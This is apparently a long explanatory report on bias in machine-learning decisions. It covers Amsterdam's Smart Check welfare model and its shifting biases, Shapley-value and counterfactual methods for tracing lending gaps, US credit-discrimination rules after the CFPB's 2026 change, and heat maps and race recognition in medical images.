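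The first two of these gaps differ because a group's false positive share equals its wrongful flag rate multiplied by the proportion of the group with nothing wrong. The figures imply that this proportion was 53.0% for Dutch applicants and 40.3% for non-Dutch applicants. When the proportion is lower, even a high wrongful flag rate produces a modest false positive share. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of exactly 13.7%, an applicant with nothing wrong would still have faced a 34% chance of a flag if non-Dutch and 26% if Dutch.

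The city's measure was easier to calculate because officials only had to investigate the people the model flagged. The wrongful flag rate also requires knowing which of the people the model did not flag had nothing wrong, and for them the city relied on caseworkers' judgment.

### The first model and the caseworkers

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Human experts reinvestigated the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Neither nationality nor gender was an input, so the differences must have come through proxies.

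The city ran the same comparison on its caseworkers, which organizations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Overall, Lighthouse Reports judged the first model more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

Selection could explain why a model trained on past investigations had the opposite bias from the people who started them, as it could explain some of Rotterdam's results. If caseworkers send women to investigators on weaker grounds than they send men, investigators will find nothing wrong in a larger share of the women's cases, and the model will learn to rate similar cases as lower risk. The published totals are not enough to confirm that this happened in Amsterdam.

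The comparison also depends on the officials who decided which flags were wrongful. If they found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants' files, they would have counted fewer flags in that group as wrongful. Both the caseworkers and the model would then look fairer to non-Dutch applicants than they were.

### Reweighting the training data

The team tried to correct the model by reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts during training. For example, suppose that the training data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and that investigators found 40 of the first group and 60 of the second investigation-worthy. A common recipe chooses weights that make the two groups' rates equal:

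| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, nothing wrong | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, nothing wrong | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the outcome. An input that helped the model mainly as a proxy for nationality becomes less useful, and its curve flattens. The training software needs each past applicant's nationality to set the weights, but the finished model does not use it. These numbers are invented, but Amsterdam adjusted its four weights in the same directions.

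In testing, the correction made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, as the city wanted. In an internal test, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city said in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

But the team had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men remained. Full-time parents did worse than before. The first model already wrongly flagged them at a higher rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, worried that a model that treats migrants fairly on average could still treat migrant women unfairly, and that each further subgroup is harder to check.

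Reweighting also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were mistaken. It gives a model no new information about applicants, so it mostly moves errors from one group to another. A more accurate model could narrow both gaps at once, and a perfect one would wrongly flag nobody. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in describing such a trade-off as mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in how often their cases deserve investigation.

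### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The bias returned in the opposite direction:

| Stage | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Gender more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Nearly equal | Men |
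| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and Lighthouse Reports found that it was barely better than the old process at picking out applications that deserved investigation. But according to openresearch.amsterdam, where the city publishes research, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to outperform the old method with fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive.

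The pilot was poorly suited to settling this disagreement. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left no independent human decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's. The magazine article describes a human reviewing each application at the same time, but the register entry suggests this person was checking the model's label rather than screening the application without seeing that label. Lighthouse Reports' account is easier to check because it published the totals behind its analysis.

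The training data probably explains the excess flags. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 to 1. If half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of new applications do, and the two sets are otherwise alike, those odds should be multiplied by 0.07/0.93. The result is about 0.096 to 1, or a probability of roughly 9%, so the model would flag people with less than a one in ten chance of deserving investigation. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold or lowering the baseline β₀, without changing any of the curves.

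The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting removes the link between nationality and outcomes in past data, which helps later applicants only if the inputs still relate to nationality and to errors in much the same way. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier data. Chance may also have contributed, since only some of the 1,600 applicants were wrongly flagged and the number in each group was small. That would fit with the city calling its analysis inconclusive.

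### Why readable curves did not reveal the bias

The city could read every curve in Smart Check and still not know which groups it would wrongly flag. The wrongful flag rate for a group is

P(s > t | group, nothing wrong)

where t is the total at which the score reaches 0.56. The curves determine s for any given applicant. The probability also depends on which combinations of inputs are common among people in the group who have nothing wrong, and this information is not in the model.

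Suppose the only people the invented model wrongly flags are those with an earlier claim and at least three addresses. Among people with nothing wrong, this describes 12% of the men and 10% of the women in the test data, but 11% of the men and 14% of the women a year later. The model now disfavors women instead of men, although its curves haven't changed. Someone reading the curves would have found the same plausible facts about addresses and earlier claims both times.

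After a disparity has been found, explanations can help show which inputs produce it. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) argues that ordinary explanations are poorly suited to measuring unfairness, and it divides a chosen fairness measure, rather than the model's score, among the inputs. This method still starts with a measured difference between groups. *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019) also recommends using explanations alongside tests for group disparities, not in place of them.

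Testing on past applications gave group error rates only for past applicants. The live pilot added rates for the people the model was about to affect, and it also showed that the model produced too many flags. But wrongful flags in the pilot reached real applicants, who could then face an investigation or a delayed payment.

### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not meet its own condition of ruling out unintended discrimination with certainty. Pilot manager Paul de Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city council backed the alderman in April 2024.

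Critics had objected to the project long before these results. In March 2022 the Participation Council called for it to end, arguing that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart told the city in November 2023 that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify it. He also questioned whether a government should use people's past behavior to judge what they will do next, which could not be settled by testing for bias.

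Money was another concern. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. It had expected to save €2.4 million a year, but that depended on the model finding errors better than caseworkers did. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could have hired more people to contact residents in person.

Benefit recipients elsewhere have shown similar distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) reports on surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slower human decision on benefits and a faster AI decision with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than other people to accept the AI. The others overestimated recipients' trust in it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

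The main argument against stopping is that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this a decision in its own right, since the old process "in itself has characteristics like bias." Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing system discriminated, but did not see this as a reason to add a model.

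Berkers and Chen make a strong point about demanding certainty. The Rathenau Instituut, a technology research institute, had already advised the Dutch parliament in *Non discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022) that nobody can completely rule out discrimination by a learning algorithm. A city that demands certainty will therefore reject every such model, even one that is fairer than its staff. The case for keeping Smart Check is weaker, because a model about as biased as caseworkers needs some other advantage, and by Lighthouse Reports' figures it had none. If the city's more favorable evaluation is right, the choice was less clear.

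Groot Wassink did not hold caseworkers to the same standard. He later wrote to the council, in the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, that the city could not prevent bias in handling applications because everyone has some. A second employee checks each decision. The city also planned a pilot to find out whether bias plays a role, by adding random checks to the ones prompted by specific signals.

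## Lending models: tracing an approval gap to the inputs

Amsterdam's model computed each score as a sum of contributions from its inputs, so anyone with the model's curves could look up what each input added. Many lending models don't work this way, but Shapley values can express a score from any model as a sum of contributions, one for each input. If a model gives one group of loan applicants lower scores on average, an analyst can use these contributions to trace the gap to particular inputs, such as income or late payments.

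### The Shapley value

Suppose an analyst learns an applicant's inputs one at a time. At each step, the analyst updates the score they expect the model to give. The Shapley value of an input is the change in the expected score when the analyst learns that input, averaged over every order in which the inputs could come:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input j. The term v(S) is the expected score when the analyst knows only the inputs in S, and |S| is the number of inputs in that set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With two inputs, a and b, there are only two orders, so

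φₐ = ½ [v(a) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(a, b) − v(b)]

Every order starts at the average score, v(nothing), and ends at the applicant's actual score. The changes along the way must therefore add up to the difference between the two, and so must their averages:

score = average score + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Seven inputs can be ordered in 5,040 ways. Trying every order of Rotterdam's 315 inputs is infeasible, so SHAP, the usual software, approximates the average or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

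### Splitting a gap between groups

Because the parts add up to the score for each applicant, they also add up for the average applicant in a group. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels the overall average score and leaves one part per input:

gap in average score = Σ (average φⱼ in group 1 − average φⱼ in group 2)

For example, a model might compute its score as 2a + b. Group 1 averages 3 for a and 4 for b, and group 2 averages 2 for a and 4.5 for b.

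| Input | Group 1 average | Group 2 average | Weight in the score | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 |
| b | 4 | 4.5 | 1 | 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 |
| **Score** | **10** | **8.5** | | **1.5** |

Input a adds 2 points to the gap, which is more than the total gap. Input b reduces the gap by half a point because group 2 does better on b.

The split requires the same baseline for both groups. If the analyst measured each group's scores against that group's own average, the parts would add up to zero in both groups, no matter how large the gap between the groups is.

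The approval gap depends on the share of each group that falls on the approval side of the lender's cutoff, so it can differ from the gap in average scores. To split the approval gap exactly among the inputs, an analyst has to calculate Shapley values for the decision itself, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The parts then add up to the difference in approval rates.

### What the split leaves open

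The figure of 2 for input a would be the same whether a was a sound measure of ability to repay or a proxy for group membership. It would also be the same whether group 2 really had lower values of a or the lender had recorded those values wrongly.

The SHAP tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* demonstrates the problem on 10,000 simulated loan applicants. Men and women in the simulation are equally likely to default, so any gap in predicted risk comes from an error the tutorial introduces on purpose. When it understates each woman's income by a random amount of up to $30,000, the model rates women as riskier than men, and the split correctly assigns the gap to reported income. But the split would look the same if women really did earn less. To find out which was true, someone would have to check the income records against another source, such as tax returns.

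Errors in the target are harder to locate. In another run, the records list 40% of men but only 30% of women as having defaulted, although the true rates are equal. The four original inputs carry almost no information about sex, so no gap appears at first. The tutorial then adds a score for purchases of a certain brand, and women tend to score higher. The model uses this score to reproduce the error, and the split attributes the resulting gap to the purchases, although the simulation measured them correctly.

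Adding sex to the inputs and retraining the model helps separate the two kinds of error. The part of the gap attributed to the purchase score moves to sex, while a part caused by understated job histories stays with job history. The separation is clean because sex has no real connection with default in the simulation. In real data, sex would also pick up any true difference in risk that the other inputs missed, so attributing a large part of the gap to sex would not prove that the records were wrong.

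The split can also reveal a problem when there is no overall gap. When both errors are present, understated job histories raise women's predicted risk and missing defaults lower it by about as much, so a test of average scores shows no gap. The split shows two large parts with opposite signs. Women who do not buy the brand still get worse scores than they should.

### A perfect copy of gender

When inputs are correlated, different versions of the Shapley value can give different results. The versions differ in how they calculate v(S), the expected score when some inputs are unknown. The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs with values from randomly chosen applicants, regardless of the known inputs. The conditional version uses only applicants who match on the known inputs. Popoola and Sheppard define SHAP by the conditional version in their survey of explanation fairness, while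 the loan tutorial's code compares each applicant with a random sample of others, as in the interventional version.

Suppose the inputs are gender and a perfect copy of it, such as a title that is always "Mr." for men and "Ms." for women. The model ignores gender and uses only the title, scoring 1 for "Mr." and 0 for "Ms." Half the applicants are men. For a man, the expected scores are:

| What the analyst knows | Interventional version | Conditional version |
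|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gender only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Title only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The second row makes the difference. The interventional version gives this man a random title, so knowing his gender does not change the expected score. The conditional version considers only other men, all of whom have the title "Mr." Gender's Shapley value is then

interventional: ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

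conditional: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

The total to divide is 0.5, the difference between this man's score and the average. The first version assigns none of it to gender and the second assigns half, and the parts add up to 0.5 in both.

Each answer is partly right, since the model's formula doesn't contain gender but its decisions follow gender exactly. An auditor who wants to know which inputs the formula uses needs the interventional version, while one looking for proxies learns more from the conditional version. However, the conditional version gives credit to harmless inputs that the model ignores but that happen to correlate with the ones it uses. It also divides the credit further with each added copy of an input. A second title field would reduce gender's share from a half to a third, much as Rotterdam's importance ranking spread the effect of language over some 20 inputs.

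Real data can contain near-copies of gender. Adult Income, a widely used set of US census records, has a family relationship field in which "wife" always appears with female and "husband" with male. In *On Detecting Biased Predictions with Post-hoc Explanation Methods*, Ruggeri, Dethise and Canini (2023) trained neural networks on these records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They removed the sex field, the relationship field or both, and found that the protected attribute was not always the input behind a model's bias.

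Ruggeri and colleagues also examined a model of creditworthiness trained on data from 800 German borrowers. To find individual biased decisions in both datasets, they switched each person's sex, swapped "wife" and "husband" where these applied, and noted whether the decision changed. They then checked whether three explanation tools, including SHAP, would have identified the same people. The tools sometimes disagreed and often missed biased decisions about individuals. The researchers found them more useful for detecting patterns across a whole dataset.

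### Race in New York home-loan decisions

Race can also have a low share overall but a much larger one among some applicants. Giudici and Neelakantan, in *Shapley values and fairness*, looked for this in 157,269 home-loan applications from New York in 2017. All the applications met the standards of the Federal Housing Administration or the government-sponsored companies that back US mortgages, but lenders refused about 6% of them. About 8% of the applicants were Black and the rest were White.

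The researchers trained their own models to predict the lenders' refusals from seven inputs: race, gender, income, loan amount, loan purpose, loan type and whether the lender would be first in line for repayment. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The other was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Because refusals were rare, they discarded approved applications at random until the two outcomes were balanced. They trained each model on 70% of the data. They then added up each input's Shapley values across applicants and expressed each sum as a share of the total.

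They then divided the applications at the median loan amount and repeated the process for larger and smaller loans, without loan amount as an input. Race received these shares:

| Applications | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34% (1st of 7 inputs) | 3% (last of 7) |
| Larger loans | 43% (1st of 6) | 91% (1st of 6) |
| Smaller loans | 13% (2nd of 6) | 1% (5th of 6) |

Race appears to have almost no influence on the random forest's predictions across all loans, but it is the dominant influence when the comparison is restricted to larger loans. Giudici and Neelakantan call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

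An invented example shows how the paradox can hide a gap in approvals. A lender approves 18 of 20 small loans and 40 of 80 large ones for group A, and 48 of 60 small loans and 10 of 40 large ones for group B. Each group gets 58 approvals out of 100. Yet group B has a lower approval rate for both small loans (80% against 90%) and large ones (25% against 50%). The overall rates match only because group B applied for more small loans, which are easier to get.

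The New York result is less clear-cut because the three rows of the table describe three random forests, each trained on a different set of applications. A stricter test would have used only the forest trained on all the data and compared its Shapley values for larger and smaller loans. The change from 3% to 91% may partly reflect incidental differences in how much each forest relied on each input.

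The 91% is race's share of the importance assigned to the six inputs. The study wrongly describes it as a share of the refused loans. Race could have a 91% share even if none of the inputs predicted refusals well. The shares also do not show whether being Black raised or lowered the predicted chance of refusal. The published correlation between race and refusal gives a better sense of scale. It implies that lenders refused Black applicants about 4 percentage points more often than White applicants, which is a large difference when the average refusal rate is 6%.

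Even that difference does not establish discrimination. The seven inputs did not include credit scores, existing debts or payment history, so the effect attributed to race may reflect financial differences that lenders could see but that were missing from the models' data.

The study's decision to split the loans by amount is also open to question. Giudici and Neelakantan chose loan amount for its high correlation with race, but that correlation was only 0.05, against 0.16 for loan type. They also tested whether the inputs ranked similarly in the two halves, and found no significant correlation between the rankings for either kind of model. They interpreted this as a significant difference between larger and smaller loans for the logistic regression, but as no significant difference for the random forest. With only six inputs to rank, the test could hardly have shown whether the rankings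 differed.

The study therefore gives good reason to distrust a low overall share for race, but it is weak evidence of how New York lenders treated applicants for larger loans.

### Matching individual applicants

Analysts can make a closer comparison by pairing individual applicants. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) matched each person with a real applicant from the other group who had the same recorded outcome and the most similar finances, then compared the model's attributions for the two. This can reveal differences that approval rates miss, such as when the model approves both applicants but relies mainly on credit score for one and employment history for the other.

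The researchers used integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the applicant's inputs. The choice of baseline can distort the comparison between applicants. Suppose one applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and the matched applicant earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. The first earns $10,000 more than their group's average and the second earns $7,000 more than theirs, so income appears to help the second applicant less even though they earn more. If both are measured from the first group's average, they are $10,000 and $12,000 above it. The researchers therefore used the first applicant's baseline for both.

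The method was tested on simulated data, German credit records, the Adult Income data and US mortgage applications. Models adjusted by earlier methods to give equal outcomes still showed substantial differences in attributions between matched applicants. Penalizing these differences during training reduced them considerably, with a modest loss in performance.

Some of the differences may come from the matching. The pairs have similar finances but can differ in everything else, including where they live, so a model that applies the same formula to everyone can still produce different attributions for them. Matching on the recorded outcome is also a problem when that outcome is a lender's past decision. If lenders wrongly refused some Black applicants, the method pairs them with White applicants whom lenders also refused, and treats the two as equally creditworthy.

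### Comparing counterfactual explanations by group

An analyst who collects counterfactual explanations for many refused applicants can count how often each input appears in each group. In this invented example, the computer changes one input at a time to a set reference value and checks whether the refusal becomes an approval:

| Input changed | Refused women approved | Refused men approved | Difference |
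|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40% | 45% | −5 points |
| Years in current job | 35% | 15% | +20 points |
| Existing debt | 30% | 32% | −2 points |

The columns need not add up to 100%, since some people have several ways to reverse a refusal and others have none. Income is the most common obstacle for both groups, but years in the current job is the one that holds back women in particular. The lender would then have to consider whether job tenure predicts repayment well enough to justify its effect, given that women are more likely to have taken time off work to raise children.

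Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) use this approach in *PreCoF* to find two kinds of bias. Explicit bias is direct use of a protected attribute, which they detect when changing that attribute alone reverses a decision. To find implicit bias, which works through proxies, they remove the protected attribute, retrain the model and compare which inputs appear in each group's explanations. On the Adult Income data, marital status was the input most over-represented in women's explanations compared with men's.

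The group's clearest published numbers come from criminal justice. *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models*, by Goethals, Martens and Calders, describes a model trained on records of juvenile offenders in Catalonia to predict reoffending. Among foreigners whom the model expected to reoffend, 25% would have received the opposite prediction if they had been local, while no local would have received a better prediction by being foreign. After the researchers removed foreign status and retrained the model, changes to an input called national group appeared more often in foreigners' explanations than in locals'. National group is an obvious proxy for foreign status, but the same procedure can flag proxies that nobody would have guessed.

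A refused applicant needs advice they can follow, so software that explains a bank's decisions to customers often excludes changes to fixed characteristics. Goethals and colleagues include such changes when auditing a model, because an explanation such as "change your native language to English" is valuable evidence of bias even though an applicant can't act on it.

Other researchers compare the size of the required change instead of the inputs involved. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), a survey of these methods, calls this size the burden.

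Counterfactual explanations and Shapley values can give different answers about the same input, because the first concern a decision and the second a score. If the lender uses the earlier model, which scores 2a + b, and approves scores of 9 or more, a typical member of group 2, with a = 2 and b = 4.5, scores 8.5 and is refused. Raising b to 5 would reverse the refusal, so a counterfactual explanation can present b as an obstacle. In the Shapley split, b narrows the gap between the groups' scores, because group 2 already does better on b than group 1.

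Goethals and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations may also differ greatly between two models trained on the same data, so a finding about one lender's model is weak evidence about another's. A model's owner can manipulate either kind of explanation to hide bias, so an audit cannot rely on explanations alone.

### US rules on reasons for refusal

US law already requires lenders to explain individual refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans credit discrimination by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies it through rules called Regulation B. Lenders must notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a refusal notice must either give specific reasons or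 tell applicants that they can request them within 60 days.

Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, those reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. This applies even when a factor's connection to repayment is unclear, as with the age of an applicant's car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against someone, so a notice can list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

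Lenders may choose among several methods of selecting the reasons. The commentary describes two, which compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just passed. The choice can change the leading reason. Suppose that a refused applicant has inputs of 2 and 3 in the model that scores 2a + b:

| | Points from a | Points from b |
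|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 4 | 3 |
| Average of all applicants | 5 | 4.25 |
| Average of applicants who only just passed | 5.5 | 3.6 |

This person's largest shortfall is 1.25 points on b when compared with all applicants, but 1.5 points on a when compared with those who only just passed. Both answers accurately describe the model, and the rules allow either method. For a model that simply adds up points, the comparison with all applicants gives the same shortfalls as Shapley values.

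Each refusal notice concerns one person, so only comparing many notices by group could show whether a factor disadvantages one group more than another.

### US rules on unintended discrimination

In 2026 the CFPB withdrew its support for disparate impact, the legal theory under which such comparisons matter most. Under this theory, a neutral policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks a legitimate justification. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Since 1977, Regulation B had cited congressional reports as evidence that the credit law covered disparate impact.

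The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), rejects that interpretation. The agency adopted it as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments. The CFPB argues that the law's text does not mention disparate impact or include the language about effects that courts have relied on in other laws. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under housing and employment law but has never decided whether credit law allows them. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*.

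Under the CFPB's amended commentary, *Comment for 1002.6*, a neutral factor violates the credit law only if it works as a proxy and the lender designed or applied it to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. A Shapley split can show that an input produces most of a gap, but not what the lender intended. The change also weakens the claim in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* that different reasoning for similar applicants is unlawful even when approval rates are equal, because a difference that arises by accident through neutral inputs would not be a violation under the amended commentary.

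Long-standing rules specific to age allow a lender to use it directly in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that the system treats applicants aged 62 or older at least as favorably as younger ones.

Other laws still cover unintended discrimination in some loans. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate-impact claims remain available for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, so the change mainly affects credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit. State laws also apply, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. A national lender may therefore still need to look for unexplained gaps.

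Federal enforcement has weakened further since the rule came out. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces federal antidiscrimination law, had stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims by August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League (a civil rights organization) and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued in federal court to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Consumer Law Center, which announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund. It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

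## Occupational and medical images: what heat maps show and miss

People can read a list of attributions for a lending model because its inputs have names, such as income or late payments, but an image classifier's inputs are pixels, and the attribution for a single pixel means little. Heat maps instead show attributions for whole regions of a picture. In photographs of people at work, they can give a strong hint of gender bias. Bias is harder to detect this way in medical images, because networks can recognize a patient's race in an X-ray from cues that radiologists cannot see.

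### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to make heat maps for convolutional neural networks. These networks slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that records how strongly its pattern appears at each position. Detectors in later layers respond to larger patterns, such as hair or a collar, and Grad-CAM uses the last layer that produces feature maps.

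The method first gives each feature map a weight, then adds up the weighted maps:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the network's score for one class, such as "nurse," before the network converts its scores to probabilities. Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in each map. The weight αₖ is the average of the gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) over all cells of the map. The second line sets negative totals to zero, because those cells count against the class.

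The networks in the paper had 14 × 14 grids, which software stretches to fit the picture. The resulting heat map is a blur over a face or a sleeve, too coarse to pick out thin objects such as bicycles.

Grad-CAM's averaging step can also highlight the wrong place. Suppose a feature map with four cells responds to cloth. Its value is 4 over a doctor's coat, 4 over a curtain and 0 elsewhere. Only the coat cell affects the "doctor" score, with a gradient of 2. The average gradient is 2/4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives the coat and the curtain 0.5 × 4 = 2 each, even though the curtain cell doesn't affect the score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) identifies this weakness and proposes multiplying each cell by its own gradient, which would give the coat 8 and the curtain 0.

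Selvaraju and colleagues compared their Grad-CAM heat maps with maps made by the slower method of covering parts of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That was better than three earlier methods, which reached between 0.168 and 0.220, but still weak.

### The doctor-and-nurse experiment

To show that heat maps can reveal bias, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses. They took the top 250 pictures for each job from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but got only 82% right on a separate test set.

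The heat maps showed that the network was relying on faces and hairstyles. It had labeled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, kept the number of pictures per job the same, and retrained the network. It then got 90% right on a more balanced test set. In the published examples, the new heat maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

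A rule that labeled every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for 85.5% of the original pictures, but for only 50% of a set with equal numbers of men and women in each job. If the test set was balanced this way, the first network must have used cues other than gender to reach 82% accuracy.

The heat maps led the researchers to suspect gender bias, and they confirmed it by counting the men and women in the pictures. Comparing error rates for men and women would also have revealed the bias, without access to gradients, but someone would first have had to think to check for gender bias and label the pictures by gender. The published accuracy figures are not broken down by gender, so they do not show how much retraining reduced the gap between men and women.

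*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) proposes ways to measure bias using Grad-CAM maps of doctors and nurses but no gender labels. One measure greatly overestimated the bias of an unbiased network when the maps were imperfect.

### Recognizing race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. People cannot see this cue as they can see gender cues in a photograph of a face, and radiologists generally consider the task almost impossible.

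The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random patient from a given group higher than a random patient from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They remained accurate on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

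Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find the cue, first by predicting race from other facts about the patients and then by damaging the images:

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |
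| X-ray with the regions highlighted by heat maps covered | 0.67 or higher |

Body build and disease could not explain the result. The researchers also tested bone density by removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone appears, and the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95.

Filtering the images did not isolate the cue either. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter keeps edges and texture. Networks could recognize race from either kind of image, even after heavy high-pass filtering had left no anatomy visible to a person. Shrinking the X-rays to 4 × 4 pixels reduced accuracy but left it above chance.

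The researchers also masked parts of the images. Networks recognized race more accurately from the area outside the lungs than from the lungs alone, and most accurately from the whole image. When the researchers divided X-rays into nine rectangles, removing any one made little difference, and in most cases a single rectangle was enough for almost full accuracy. The information about race seems to be repeated across the image. A heat map can therefore highlight one area while many others carry the same information, which is why covering the highlighted area did not stop the networks from recognizing race.

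Later studies partly explain how networks can predict race from X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites one showing that the counts of light and dark pixels alone are enough. Another found that the view, meaning whether the beam enters through the patient's chest or back, contributes substantially. Hospital staff choose the view, so some of the signal may come from how they take the image. This weakens Gichoya and colleagues' argument that the networks did not depend on differences in imaging practice.

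Race is also harder to recognize in some images than others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could accurately predict age and sex, but not race, from heart ultrasound videos. Their limited success with race seemed to come from predicting other patient characteristics that differed between the racial groups.

Pathology slides fall in between. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), Chen, Verma and colleagues analyzed 1.3 million stained tissue slides from 257,322 patients at a New York hospital system. Across 25 organs, the average AUC was 0.828 for predicting sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for race. The AUC for race ranged from 0.526 in the pancreas, barely above chance, to 0.793 in skin.

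Patients of different races have different mixes of diseases, so Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison among patients with similar diagnoses. The average AUC for race fell by only about 0.012. They used a language model to search the medical literature for possible explanations, but did not locate the remaining cue in the slides. For skin, one candidate is pigment in the outer layer, but doctors' decisions about which patients to biopsy could also be responsible.

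### Generated counterfactual images

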